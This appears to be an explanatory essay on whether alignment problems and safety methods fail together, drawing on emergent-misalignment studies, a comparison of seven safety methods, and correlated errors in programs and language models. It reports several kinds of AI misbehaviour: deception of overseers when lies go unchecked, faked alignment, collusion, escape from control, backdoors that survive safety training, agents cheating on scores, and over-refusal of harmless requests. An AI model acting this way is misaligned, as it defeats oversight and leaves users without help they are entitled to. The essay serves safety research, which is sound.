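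Training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found the same pattern at OpenAI with medical advice. They trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers about health, and its score on a health test fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three tests unrelated to health also fell, by 0.36 on a test of general misalignment, 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment, and 0.27 on a test of whether it followed OpenAI's written rules.

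Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) traced emergent misalignment to what they call persona features. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, these are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to toxic or adversarial characters, and strengthening them made the model misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Tom Dupré la Tour later found that training on bad advice weakens other features associated with a helpful assistant, and that strengthening those features again can restore good behaviour. Persona features are therefore a common cause that researchers can act on directly.

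Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues took a standard mixture of training tasks and replaced 5% of it with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone, the health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and the average gain was 11.3 percentage points. On coding tasks with no honest solution, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It did significantly worse on one test.

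The team also trained models on conversations about many subjects. When they rewarded general helpfulness in these conversations instead of good conduct, the models did not improve significantly on other tests, so the gains came from rewarding good conduct. More frequent refusals explain only part of the effect. The model rewarded for good conduct refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. It still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only requests that both models answered.

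The tests may depend on the same trait even though their subjects differ. Admitting uncertainty about a drug and admitting that a program doesn't work both require honesty, so greater honesty could improve both results. It might not help with parts of alignment that don't depend on honesty.

### Do alignment scores rise and fall together?

If a few traits governed most behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test would tend to do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this using 33 tests and 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce (95% of random shuffles of the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029). For a typical pair of tests, a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other. After the researchers removed the influence of general ability, the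 average fell to 0.063. Even two tests of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, were not strongly correlated.

The scores had some common structure. A single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and accepting shutdown, using 904 scenarios. Models that scored well on one behaviour tended to score well on others, a pattern Petrova and Burden compare to the general factor in human intelligence tests. Self-preservation was the exception, because models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment in general.

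The choice of models may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Petrova and Burden's overall scores ranged from 2.92 out of 5 for a Mistral model to 4.66 for one of Anthropic's. A developer that invests heavily in safety training probably works on many behaviours at once, so its scores would rise together even if the behaviours had nothing else in common. Models from a single company vary less in how much safety training they receive. Petrova and Burden also used one AI judge for all the scenarios. The judge's scores matched people's well, but its reasons often differed, and a bias towards a certain style of answer could have raised many of a model's scores together.

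### Does fixing one failure fix others?

To find out whether fixing one failure also reduces others, researchers have to fix one and then measure the rest. Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery of users' opinions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

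In the main experiments, each team worked on one failure. The best methods reduced it, and the improvement carried over to a new test of the same failure and to larger models. But the researchers didn't score the other nine failures, so these experiments don't show whether a method that reduces deception also reduces flattery.

A smaller experiment suggests a fix can be very narrow. One team tried to improve a model's score on a single test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on another test of prompt injection, and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three more teams each worked on a single test of harmful requests, and their best methods produced almost no average change on the tests they hadn't seen. Chen and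 colleagues got better results when a team had to improve scores on several tests of the same failure together.

They also ran the agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time they scored each trained version on ten kinds of harmful behaviour together, using 548 simulated conversations per version. Of the smaller model's 340 versions, 116 improved on all ten, as did 141 of the larger model's 227. Harmful uplift, meaning help with dangerous activities, worsened most often, in 135 versions of the smaller model and 51 of the larger.

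The scoring favoured methods that improved all ten measures, and a check rejected any version that became significantly worse on one, so the agents were searching for methods without trade-offs. Their success shows that one round of training can reduce all ten problems, but not that a method aimed at one problem would have helped with the other nine.

### From present behaviour to future research

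Even a strong correlation between test scores wouldn't show that future research problems will be hard or easy together. Test scores compare models that already exist, while the difficulty of a research problem is the amount of work it would take to find a method that nobody has yet. Similarly, pupils who are good at arithmetic may also tend to be good at spelling, but that is no reason to expect mathematicians and linguists to solve their hardest open problems in the same decade.

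The tests also cover only what people can already measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that have public tests, and they point out that new or rare failures may have none. Supervising an AI whose work no human can follow is a central part of alignment, and their experiments don't measure progress on it.

Capable systems could also make the scores misleading. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a hypothetical assistant that answers accurately whenever someone could quickly catch it lying, but tells its overseers what they want to hear when nobody can check. Such an assistant might do well on every test. Researchers could then mistake its scores for progress on every part of the problem, when the scores had risen together only because the assistant could tell when a lie would be caught.

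Emergent misalignment is probably better evidence about the future than the correlations are, because researchers have begun to identify the mechanism behind it. Nobody yet knows whether narrow training will still change the general character of much more capable systems. If it does, success and failure will continue to spread from one part of the alignment problem to another.

### Speed and time

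More time would ease many of the difficulties Soares and Bensinger describe at once, but some more than others. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Studying failures that appear only when an AI works for days would require much longer experiments, and the researchers worry that alignment could therefore fall behind capabilities.

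In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is most convinced by one reason to pause AI development: safety research could catch up. He is less sure that governments would use the time to adapt, because they responded quickly to the coronavirus pandemic but slowly to climate change. If he is right, extra time is more likely to make the technical parts of the problem easier together than to make the political parts easier.

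Even if AI takes decades to approach human ability, it might then improve sharply within months. Supervisors might then have no chance to correct a system after it starts to deceive them and before it can escape their control. A sudden jump would also make it easier for one system to overpower everyone else before other people's AI systems could help them resist. Fast improvement could therefore make both alignment and the defences against misaligned AI less likely to work.

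All this suggests that slow progress is good news, but it could also be a sign that alignment is hard. Progress may be slow because each year of research adds little capability, perhaps because small experiments reveal little about large systems and theory doesn't fill the gap. Alignment researchers also rely on small experiments and theory, so each year of their work would achieve little too. Fast progress would then suggest that alignment research is also productive.

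To see how this affects the chance of success, suppose researchers are equally likely to have two years or ten, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They succeed if they have enough time. The table uses two invented sets of requirements.

| How speed and difficulty are linked | Easy takes 1.5 years, hard takes 8 | Easy takes 3 years, hard takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 75% | 25% |
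| Slow progress, hard alignment | 100% | 0% |
| Fast progress, hard alignment | 50% | 50% |

If slow progress goes with hard alignment, good news about one comes with bad news about the other, which partly cancels it. Very good and very bad combinations become rarer, and the outcome depends on whether researchers can succeed in the cases in between. They always can in the first column and never can in the second.

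The opposite link, between fast progress and hard alignment, is also possible. General intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles. If so, capabilities might jump suddenly, and alignment would probably be harder. It isn't clear which link is stronger. Neither applies to a slowdown that people choose, because a law limiting AI development, for example, gives researchers more time without implying that their research is less productive.

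### The competence of developers and governments

Soares treats humanity's general competence as the main link between his hurdles, but how much competence matters depends on how hard alignment is.

At the easy end of the ten-level scale, simple methods work if developers apply them properly. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of an AI system for automated research that tried to get round limits on its computing use and download unauthorised software. Its objective rewarded finishing the research but left out the limits, a mistake that ordinary testing and debugging can fix. At the other end, alignment is impossible even for competent researchers, who can help only by stopping people from building the system.

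Carlsmith pointed out that a research community that isn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the problem. Similarly, greater competence can make up for some difficulty. A forecaster who lists "alignment is easy" and "researchers are competent" as separate requirements for survival will therefore underestimate the chance of survival.

Competence also varies between organisations. In Petrova and Burden's tests, models with private weights scored 0.65 points higher on average than models with publicly downloadable weights. Good results at one company may therefore be weak evidence of how carefully its competitors work, or of whether a government would notice the difference.

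### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems that do alignment research could speed up work on many parts at once. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while human experts were paid $150 an hour. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and for each of the seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, labour this cheap should help with any part where progress can be scored reliably.

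It may help much less with parts that have no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. If one model does the research on several parts, a single blind spot could also spoil its work on all of them.

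Errors could build up if each system helps to align its successor. Barak models misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously as AI systems improve one another. He thinks it is very unlikely to stay constant, so he expects it to grow or shrink. If misalignment fell by 10% each generation, it would be at 12% of its original level after twenty generations. If it rose by 10% each generation, it would be 6.7 times as high. AI labour could therefore make extreme outcomes more likely, as the easy and hard worlds did. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink, but he says this remains to be seen. He also admits that using a single quantity is a simplification, since some kinds of misalignment might grow while others shrink.

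An early trial gives some support to his optimism. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a combined measure of ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the trial covered only failures the researchers already knew how to measure.

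The agents also cheated in 39 of the main study's 1,601 runs. They mostly resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and the researchers say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more determined to cheat could corrupt the results on every part of the problem it worked on.

### Separate facts and a shared picture

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith wrote that the ease of alignment seems "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with how soon advanced AI arrives and how well society responds. How networks generalise is a fact about learning rather than politics, so there is no obvious reason why favourable generalisation should coincide with a government handling warnings well.

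He thought a connection was more likely to lie in people's beliefs. If Yudkowsky turns out to be right about how hard alignment is, that is a reason to trust his views on other subjects, including how badly society will respond. This kind of connection matters to a forecaster, but it doesn't help anyone make the parts easier.

People can also accept some of Yudkowsky's views without the others. Barak takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but he disagrees about how it would probably happen. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one AI that manipulates its training and escapes. Barak considers a gradual process, in which each AI helps build a less trustworthy successor, much more realistic. Evidence for one claim in a set of views supports the others only as far as they rest on the same assumptions.

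Carlsmith's remark may understate the connections in the world itself. The argument about research productivity links the difficulty of alignment to how fast AI improves. Difficulty could also affect how society responds. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that if alignment is extremely hard, rigorous testing could demonstrate this and build support for stopping AI development. Technical and political difficulty would then be negatively correlated, because a harder technical problem would make a strong political response more likely. But this works only if the failures are visible, and if systems hide their misalignment, people may get no warning when they most need it.

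### When solving one problem makes another worse

Some dangers call for opposite measures. Barak notes that restricting access to powerful AI can keep it from people who would misuse it, but can also concentrate power in a few companies or governments. Spreading access has the opposite effects. If a good future requires avoiding both misuse and concentrated power, reducing one danger could increase the other. This conflict is mainly between problems related to alignment rather than parts of it, because even a perfectly aligned AI could help a terrorist or dictator who controls it.

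Parts of alignment can also conflict with each other. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, the version that did best against the ten harms had a combined score of 48.0, while the best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. The researchers rejected the higher-scoring version because it refused too many harmless requests, a fault they found in 69 of the 73 versions they rejected. Refusing reasonable requests is itself an alignment failure, because the model isn't doing what its users intend. The rejected version did better than the accepted one on nine of the ten harms, so the harms mostly improved together while helpfulness got worse.

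Training against one failure may strengthen another. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that teaching a model to answer more consistently can reinforce misaligned tendencies it already has. For this reason, they had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together in Claude Opus 4.8 and rejected methods that made any of them significantly worse.

Barak thinks that better technical safety would help in most of the bad scenarios he describes, including those involving misuse of government power, because officials need trustworthy AI to oversee one another. Restricting who may use AI is much more likely than technical safety work to reduce one danger while increasing another. Two plans that are equally likely to prevent misaligned AI could therefore differ greatly in their chance of avoiding every danger, depending on whether they rely on safety research or on restricting access.

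## Do safety methods fail together?

In almost every industry where accidents can kill people, engineers rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections in case some fail. A nuclear power station has equipment designed to run reliably, instruments that detect trouble, and emergency plans in case something goes wrong anyway. Dung and Mai think that AI safety researchers used to look mostly for a single solution to alignment and now increasingly prefer defence in depth. OpenAI lists it as a core principle, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse.

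The usual picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Adding slices makes an accident much less likely if the holes are in random places, but it helps less if the slices come from the same block and have holes in the same places.

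### How much difference a few shared failures make

Dung and Mai's ten methods, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, would all fail once in ten billion cases if independent and once in ten if perfectly correlated. Nuclear engineers have a simple way to estimate cases in between, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables all the components at once, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. The remaining failures are independent. If each of n components fails with probability Q, then approximately

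P(all fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

Suppose each safety method has a 10% chance of failing and a tenth of its failures are shared, so that Q and β are both 0.1. With ten methods, the first term is 0.01 and the second is less than one in ten billion. The chance that all ten fail is therefore about a tenth of the chance that a single method fails, but about 100 million times higher than it would be if their failures were independent.

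Most of the benefit comes from the first few methods. Two methods would both fail with probability 0.018, and three would all fail with probability 0.011, so the other seven lower the risk by less than 10%. To get the risk much below 0.01, developers would have to make the methods share fewer failures or make the shared failures rarer. If only 1% of each method's failures were shared, the risk with ten methods would be 0.001.

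Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns. Nobody has such records for methods meant to align highly capable AI, so the figure of one tenth is only an illustration. The model also assumes that a common cause defeats every protection, but a real one might defeat only six out of ten.

These calculations explain why Dung and Mai often prefer research on an unusual method to research on a more reliable one that resembles existing methods. Suppose a developer's main method fails 10% of the time. One backup also fails 10% of the time, and it fails in 80% of the cases where the main method does, so both fail 8% of the time. Another backup fails 30% of the time, but independently of the main method, so both fail only 3% of the time.

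### Seven methods and seven failure modes

In an October 2025 preprint, later published in conference proceedings, Dung and Mai compared seven safety methods to find out which might fail under the same conditions. They looked for failure modes, meaning conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They focused on conditions that could affect very different methods, because a weakness specific to one method is less likely to make the others fail.

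The seven methods are:

- Human feedback (RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a system's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI gives the ratings, following principles that people have written down.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will learn to do better than its supervisor.
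- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weak AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined results, and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

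The table lists the methods that each failure mode could defeat, according to Dung and Mai's own table.

| Failure mode | Methods it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
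| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Systems generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes. Human feedback has all of them except collusion, which it avoids because people supply the ratings. The three methods overlap so much because they all take a network that has already learned most of its abilities and adjust it using judgements of its work. A system that pretends to be aligned during training can get good ratings from a person, another AI or a weaker supervisor. All three methods also depend on good behaviour in training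 carrying over to new situations.

These methods are also cheap and easy to combine, so developers are likely to use them together. A company that used all three would have less protection than it would get from three methods that fail independently.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In idealised mathematical versions of debate, honest arguments win, so a debate could expose a system that was only pretending to be aligned. Such pretence, if it starts early, is one of the two conditions that could make representation engineering fail. Representation engineering, in turn, should still work if AIs collude or if their work is very hard to judge. Neither method seems likely to cost as much as Scientist AI or iterated amplification.

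In Dung and Mai's table, debate and representation engineering share one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. In their closing discussion, they say that representation engineering is prone only to early pretence, which would leave no overlap. But their detailed analysis agrees with the table, because training a network on its internal patterns might teach it to deceive more effectively. The two methods may also be hard to combine. Debate assumes that a system becomes capable and aligned through the same training, while representation engineering adjusts a network that is already capable. And as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a state-of-the-art system.

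Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table that shares no failure mode even if every unclear entry counts as a weakness. But Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race would have a strong reason not to build one. They suggest that a publicly funded project might build one.

The published version keeps an inconsistency from Dung and Mai's preprint. In the table, early pretence and collusion aren't failure modes for iterated amplification, but according to the text, AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and is no longer among the methods with the fewest. For Scientist AI, the effect of extreme capabilities is listed as unclear in the table but as a failure mode in the text.

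### Shared conditions and joint failures

The table records Dung and Mai's judgements about which conditions could defeat which methods. It contains no probabilities, and they didn't measure any correlations. They call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain.

Two methods can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that systems generalise dangerously and that, if they do, each of two methods has an independent 0.3 chance of failing. The probability that both fail for this reason is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.018. If dangerous generalisation were certain to make both fail, the probability would be 0.2, but the table would look the same.

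Methods with different failure modes can also fail together, because the conditions that defeat them may be correlated. Collusion could defeat debate, and early pretence could defeat representation engineering. A system that hides its aims from developers is probably also more likely to collude with another AI. If each condition had a 0.3 chance of occurring and the two were independent, both would occur with probability 0.09. If early pretence raised the chance of collusion to 0.7, that probability would be 0.21.

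Safety methods can fail together for reasons that have little to do with their design. Dung and Mai point out that every method depends on people who write code and on physical devices that can break. A company that rushes one safety method will probably rush the others too.

They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising extra layers because these work differently from the seven methods. For example, restricting what a system can access may prevent harm even if its training generalised badly. Developers could also keep some methods in reserve. If systems trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method less likely to cause this. But a reserve method is useful only if developers notice the failure in time to switch.

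There is some direct evidence that safety methods can fail together. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to behave badly whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. They then tried to remove the behaviour with human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which means training against inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Even together, these three standard methods could not reliably remove it. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident.

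Methods may also turn out to be more alike than their inventors expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but a later study found that the two had similar effects on how models work.

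Goel and colleagues add that developers should want the side effects of safety methods to be correlated, even though they want the failures to be independent. If two methods each make a model refuse 5% of harmless requests, a model using both will refuse 5% if the methods block the same requests, and 10% if the refusals never overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers have much better data on joint failures in ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had reason to doubt it, because an aircraft had recently crashed when a single vibration affected all three parts of a system that was supposed to survive the loss of any one.

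Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

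Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Similar teaching didn't explain it either, since the common mistakes turned up at both universities.

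Using several programs still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004%, nearly twenty times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed only about once in a million inputs, so engineers who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated its reliability. The beta-factor model, which assumes a common cause that makes every program fail, would also have described the results poorly, because no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail.

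The mistakes behind these failures show why comparing lists of weaknesses isn't enough to predict whether methods will fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. This shared mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed together because the same unusual inputs exposed seemingly unrelated mistakes in completely different parts of the code. Similarly, two safety methods with the same listed weakness might rarely fail together, while two with different weaknesses might both fail in the same unusual situation.

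The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the technique of combining separately written programs, and from several of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them as saying that the experiment's student programmers worked casually, the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and the testing was inadequate. The critics said that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. In their own study of six programs, they had found few identical mistakes.

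Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical mistakes without testing whether the programs failed independently. They also pointed to a NASA study that had rejected independence too, using 20 programs written with a method closely related to the critics' own. In that study, the average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.02%. The critics had a stronger point about scale, since all these programs were small and students had written them. Knight and Leveson had already warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and they never claimed that using several versions was useless.

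Language models have now repeated the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents from five vendors write programs to Knight and Leveson's original specification in three programming languages. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence would predict:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
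|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but they too failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The number of joint failures was about 70 times the expected number in Pascal and Rust and about seven times in Python, compared with about ten times for the students. The observed totals are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused failures whichever language the agents used. Later human programmers also made fewer errors than the 1986 students, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are more reliable than people.

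### Language models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to rate, train and monitor other models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

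Some of this agreement is easy to explain, because models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

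The measure has limits. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models could choose the same one without sharing any deeper flaw. It also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that covers both kinds of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The researchers therefore compared how often two models gave the same answer with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy:

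similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and a score of one means they always agree. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The researchers don't know why, but question difficulty explains little of the trend, since harder questions produced only slightly more similarity.

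Both studies predate the current generation of models and used mainly multiple-choice tests, which can't capture everything that might go wrong when an AI works on its own for hours. But if the trend has continued, today's more capable models share even more of their blind spots.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a situation in which one success is enough. Up to twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty employers had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Twenty employers therefore gave applicants about as many chances as five or six independent ones would have. Part of the overlap was reasonable, since some applicants were probably unsuitable for the job. If anyone could measure how often safety methods fail together,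 a similar calculation would show how many independent protections a developer effectively has.

### When one model checks another

A second system can prevent accidents just by producing a different result from the first. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that ran two separately written signalling programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. If stopping is safe, such a system is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake. One model can check another in the same way, by solving each problem itself and raising an alarm if the answers differ.

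When one model checks another's answers, the number of errors it misses depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. For example, if two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong and the second checks the first, the second will miss more errors if they tend to make the same mistakes.

| How the checker's mistakes are related to the first model's | Share of errors it misses |
|---|---|
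| Unrelated | 7% |
| It gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 12% |
| It also gets 60% of the first model's wrong questions wrong | 36% |

The 60% agreement on wrong answers is Kim and colleagues' average, but the 60% in the last row is invented. With that invented figure, the checker misses more than five times as many errors as an equally accurate independent checker would.

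Developers also use models as judges, which mark answers right or wrong without an answer key. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the work of 39 others and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

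Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too, and underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions the judges themselves got wrong. The underrating matters when a judge supervises a more capable AI, because training that rewards answers the judge accepts may teach the AI to repeat the judge's mistakes.

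Similar mistakes may also weaken the training methods in Dung and Mai's table. Goel and colleagues tried weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above that of the weaker models supervising them. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more, and the supervisor's own knowledge accounted for part of the improvement. The correlation between similarity and gains shrank from −0.85 to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy between the models. They also couldn't show that similarity caused the smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

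If similarity is the cause, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and monitoring by another model would all become less useful as models converge.

Developers can't solve this just by choosing the checker whose mistakes are least like those of the model it checks. Suppose a weaker model gets 70% of all questions wrong, but its mistakes are unrelated to the other model's. It would miss 23% of errors, compared with 36% for the similar checker in the table. But it would also disagree with 70% of the right answers, compared with 10% for the similar checker, and people would have to investigate those false alarms. Accuracy also mattered more than diversity in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. Among the groups using language models, employers found the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of models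 chosen at random.

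## How likely is it that each part is needed?

Backup methods reduce risk only when one method can do another's job. Whether the parts of alignment have such substitutes is a separate question from whether researchers will solve them. A part is required if it has no substitute, so the outcome is bad without it however well everything else goes. It is decisive if, given how the other parts turned out, the outcome depends on whether researchers solve it.

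Solving a required part doesn't always change the outcome. If people need all five parts and have already failed at two, solving a third won't save them. The outcome can also depend on a part that isn't strictly required. For example, a building with two fire alarms can do without one of them, but if one has a flat battery, the building relies on the other.

### What a probability of need means

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives an example of an argument that makes survival look unlikely. In the example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture handles alignment competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These weren't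 Soares's own estimates, but he thought forecasters should split both survival and catastrophe into steps like this and try to reconcile the results.

Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on the probability that survival needs all three conditions, which he thought was clearly below 100%. People might survive even if advanced AI arrived within 20 years, for example. But he wasn't sure what this probability meant. It could be the probability that he should be almost certain of doom if any condition fails. He already gave survival a substantial chance in such cases, though, and he didn't like assigning probabilities to his own probabilities. He suggested asking instead how likely he would be to become confident, after more thought, that all three were needed.

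His doubt goes away if need is a fact about the world and not about anyone's confidence. A hiker can think there is a 70% chance that she needs the key to a mountain hut, because her need depends on whether the hut is locked, which she doesn't know. Similarly, whether people need 20 years to prepare depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how networks generalise and how quickly governments can act. Each full description of those facts determines which combinations of successes would be enough. The probability that a part is needed is the total probability of the descriptions in which every sufficient combination includes it.

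If luck also plays a role, need becomes a matter of degree, and the forecaster can estimate the chance of surviving without the conditions:

P(survival) = P(all hold) × P(survival | all hold) + P(not all hold) × P(survival | not all hold).

Suppose people would certainly survive if Soares's three conditions held, and would have a 20% chance otherwise. With his example figures, the chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%. This total is the same whether the 20% reflects ignorance about fixed facts, luck or both. But the 20% has to be an estimate for worlds where at least one condition has failed, and those worlds may be worse than average in other ways too.

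A single figure of this kind is enough for one overall forecast, but it doesn't show which condition people could do without, or whether, in scenarios where they need one condition, they tend to need the others too.

### What could substitute for what

Some of Soares's hurdles can substitute for one another, and people might also survive by avoiding the alignment problem altogether. If they had a 5% chance of avoiding it and otherwise a 10% chance of clearing every hurdle, their chance of survival would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. Adding hurdles could lower the 10% to almost nothing, but the chance of survival would still be at least 5%.

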